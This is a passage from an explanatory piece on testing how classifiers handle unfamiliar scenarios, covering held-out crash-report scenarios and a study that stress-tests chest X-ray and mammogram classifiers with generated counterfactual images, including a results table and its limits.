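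To test what pretraining adds, the tester could remove every crash involving a distracted driver. The word "distracted" would then appear in the training reports only after "not", so the classifier's information about the effects of distraction would have to come from pretraining. In either version, the tester should repeat the procedure with other scenarios, such as two teenage drivers, because one success could be luck. Success would make predictions about similar missing scenarios more credible but could not confirm them.

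### Evidence from medical images

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with medical images. The researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from only one make of scanner or only one sex. They then used a generative model to alter X-rays like those used in training so that they looked as if they came from the other scanner or from a patient of the other sex. For each classifier, they compared the change in performance on the altered images with the change on real images from the unfamiliar group. They also tried simple distortions, such as blurring or contrast changes, and ran a similar experiment on mammograms.

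| What changed | Correlation between predicted and real changes | Correct direction | Best correlation with a simple distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (chest X-rays) | 0.93 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex (chest X-rays) | 0.85 | 83% | about 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex (chest X-rays) | 0.95 | 100% | 0.44 |
| Scanner (mammograms) | 0.69 | 96% | below 0.69 |

Realistic alterations predicted changes in performance much better than simple distortions did. For mammograms, they usually predicted the right direction but underestimated the drop.

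The high correlations partly reflect large differences between the groups. In the chest X-ray scanner experiment, performance fell on one make of scanner and rose on the other. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was only 0.49. It would be about 0.53 if the method ranked all nine classifiers tested on one scanner above all nine tested on the other but ordered each group at random. This is therefore good evidence that the method can predict which change of scanner will cause problems, but not that it can predict which classifier will handle the change best.

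The study also measured changes in performance, not which labels gained or lost probability. The classifiers had no training images from the unfamiliar group, but the generative model was trained on images from both scanners and both sexes, without the pneumonia labels. Stammel and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to changes represented in the available data.

A version of this test for crash reports would not need a generative model, because a program can change a database field directly. It would be harder to ensure that the scenario was new to the classifier. Removing crashes with two distracted drivers from the fine-tuning data would still leave news stories about such crashes in the pretraining text. Using crashes that happened after pretraining ended would at least ensure that the pretraining text did not describe the test cases themselves.
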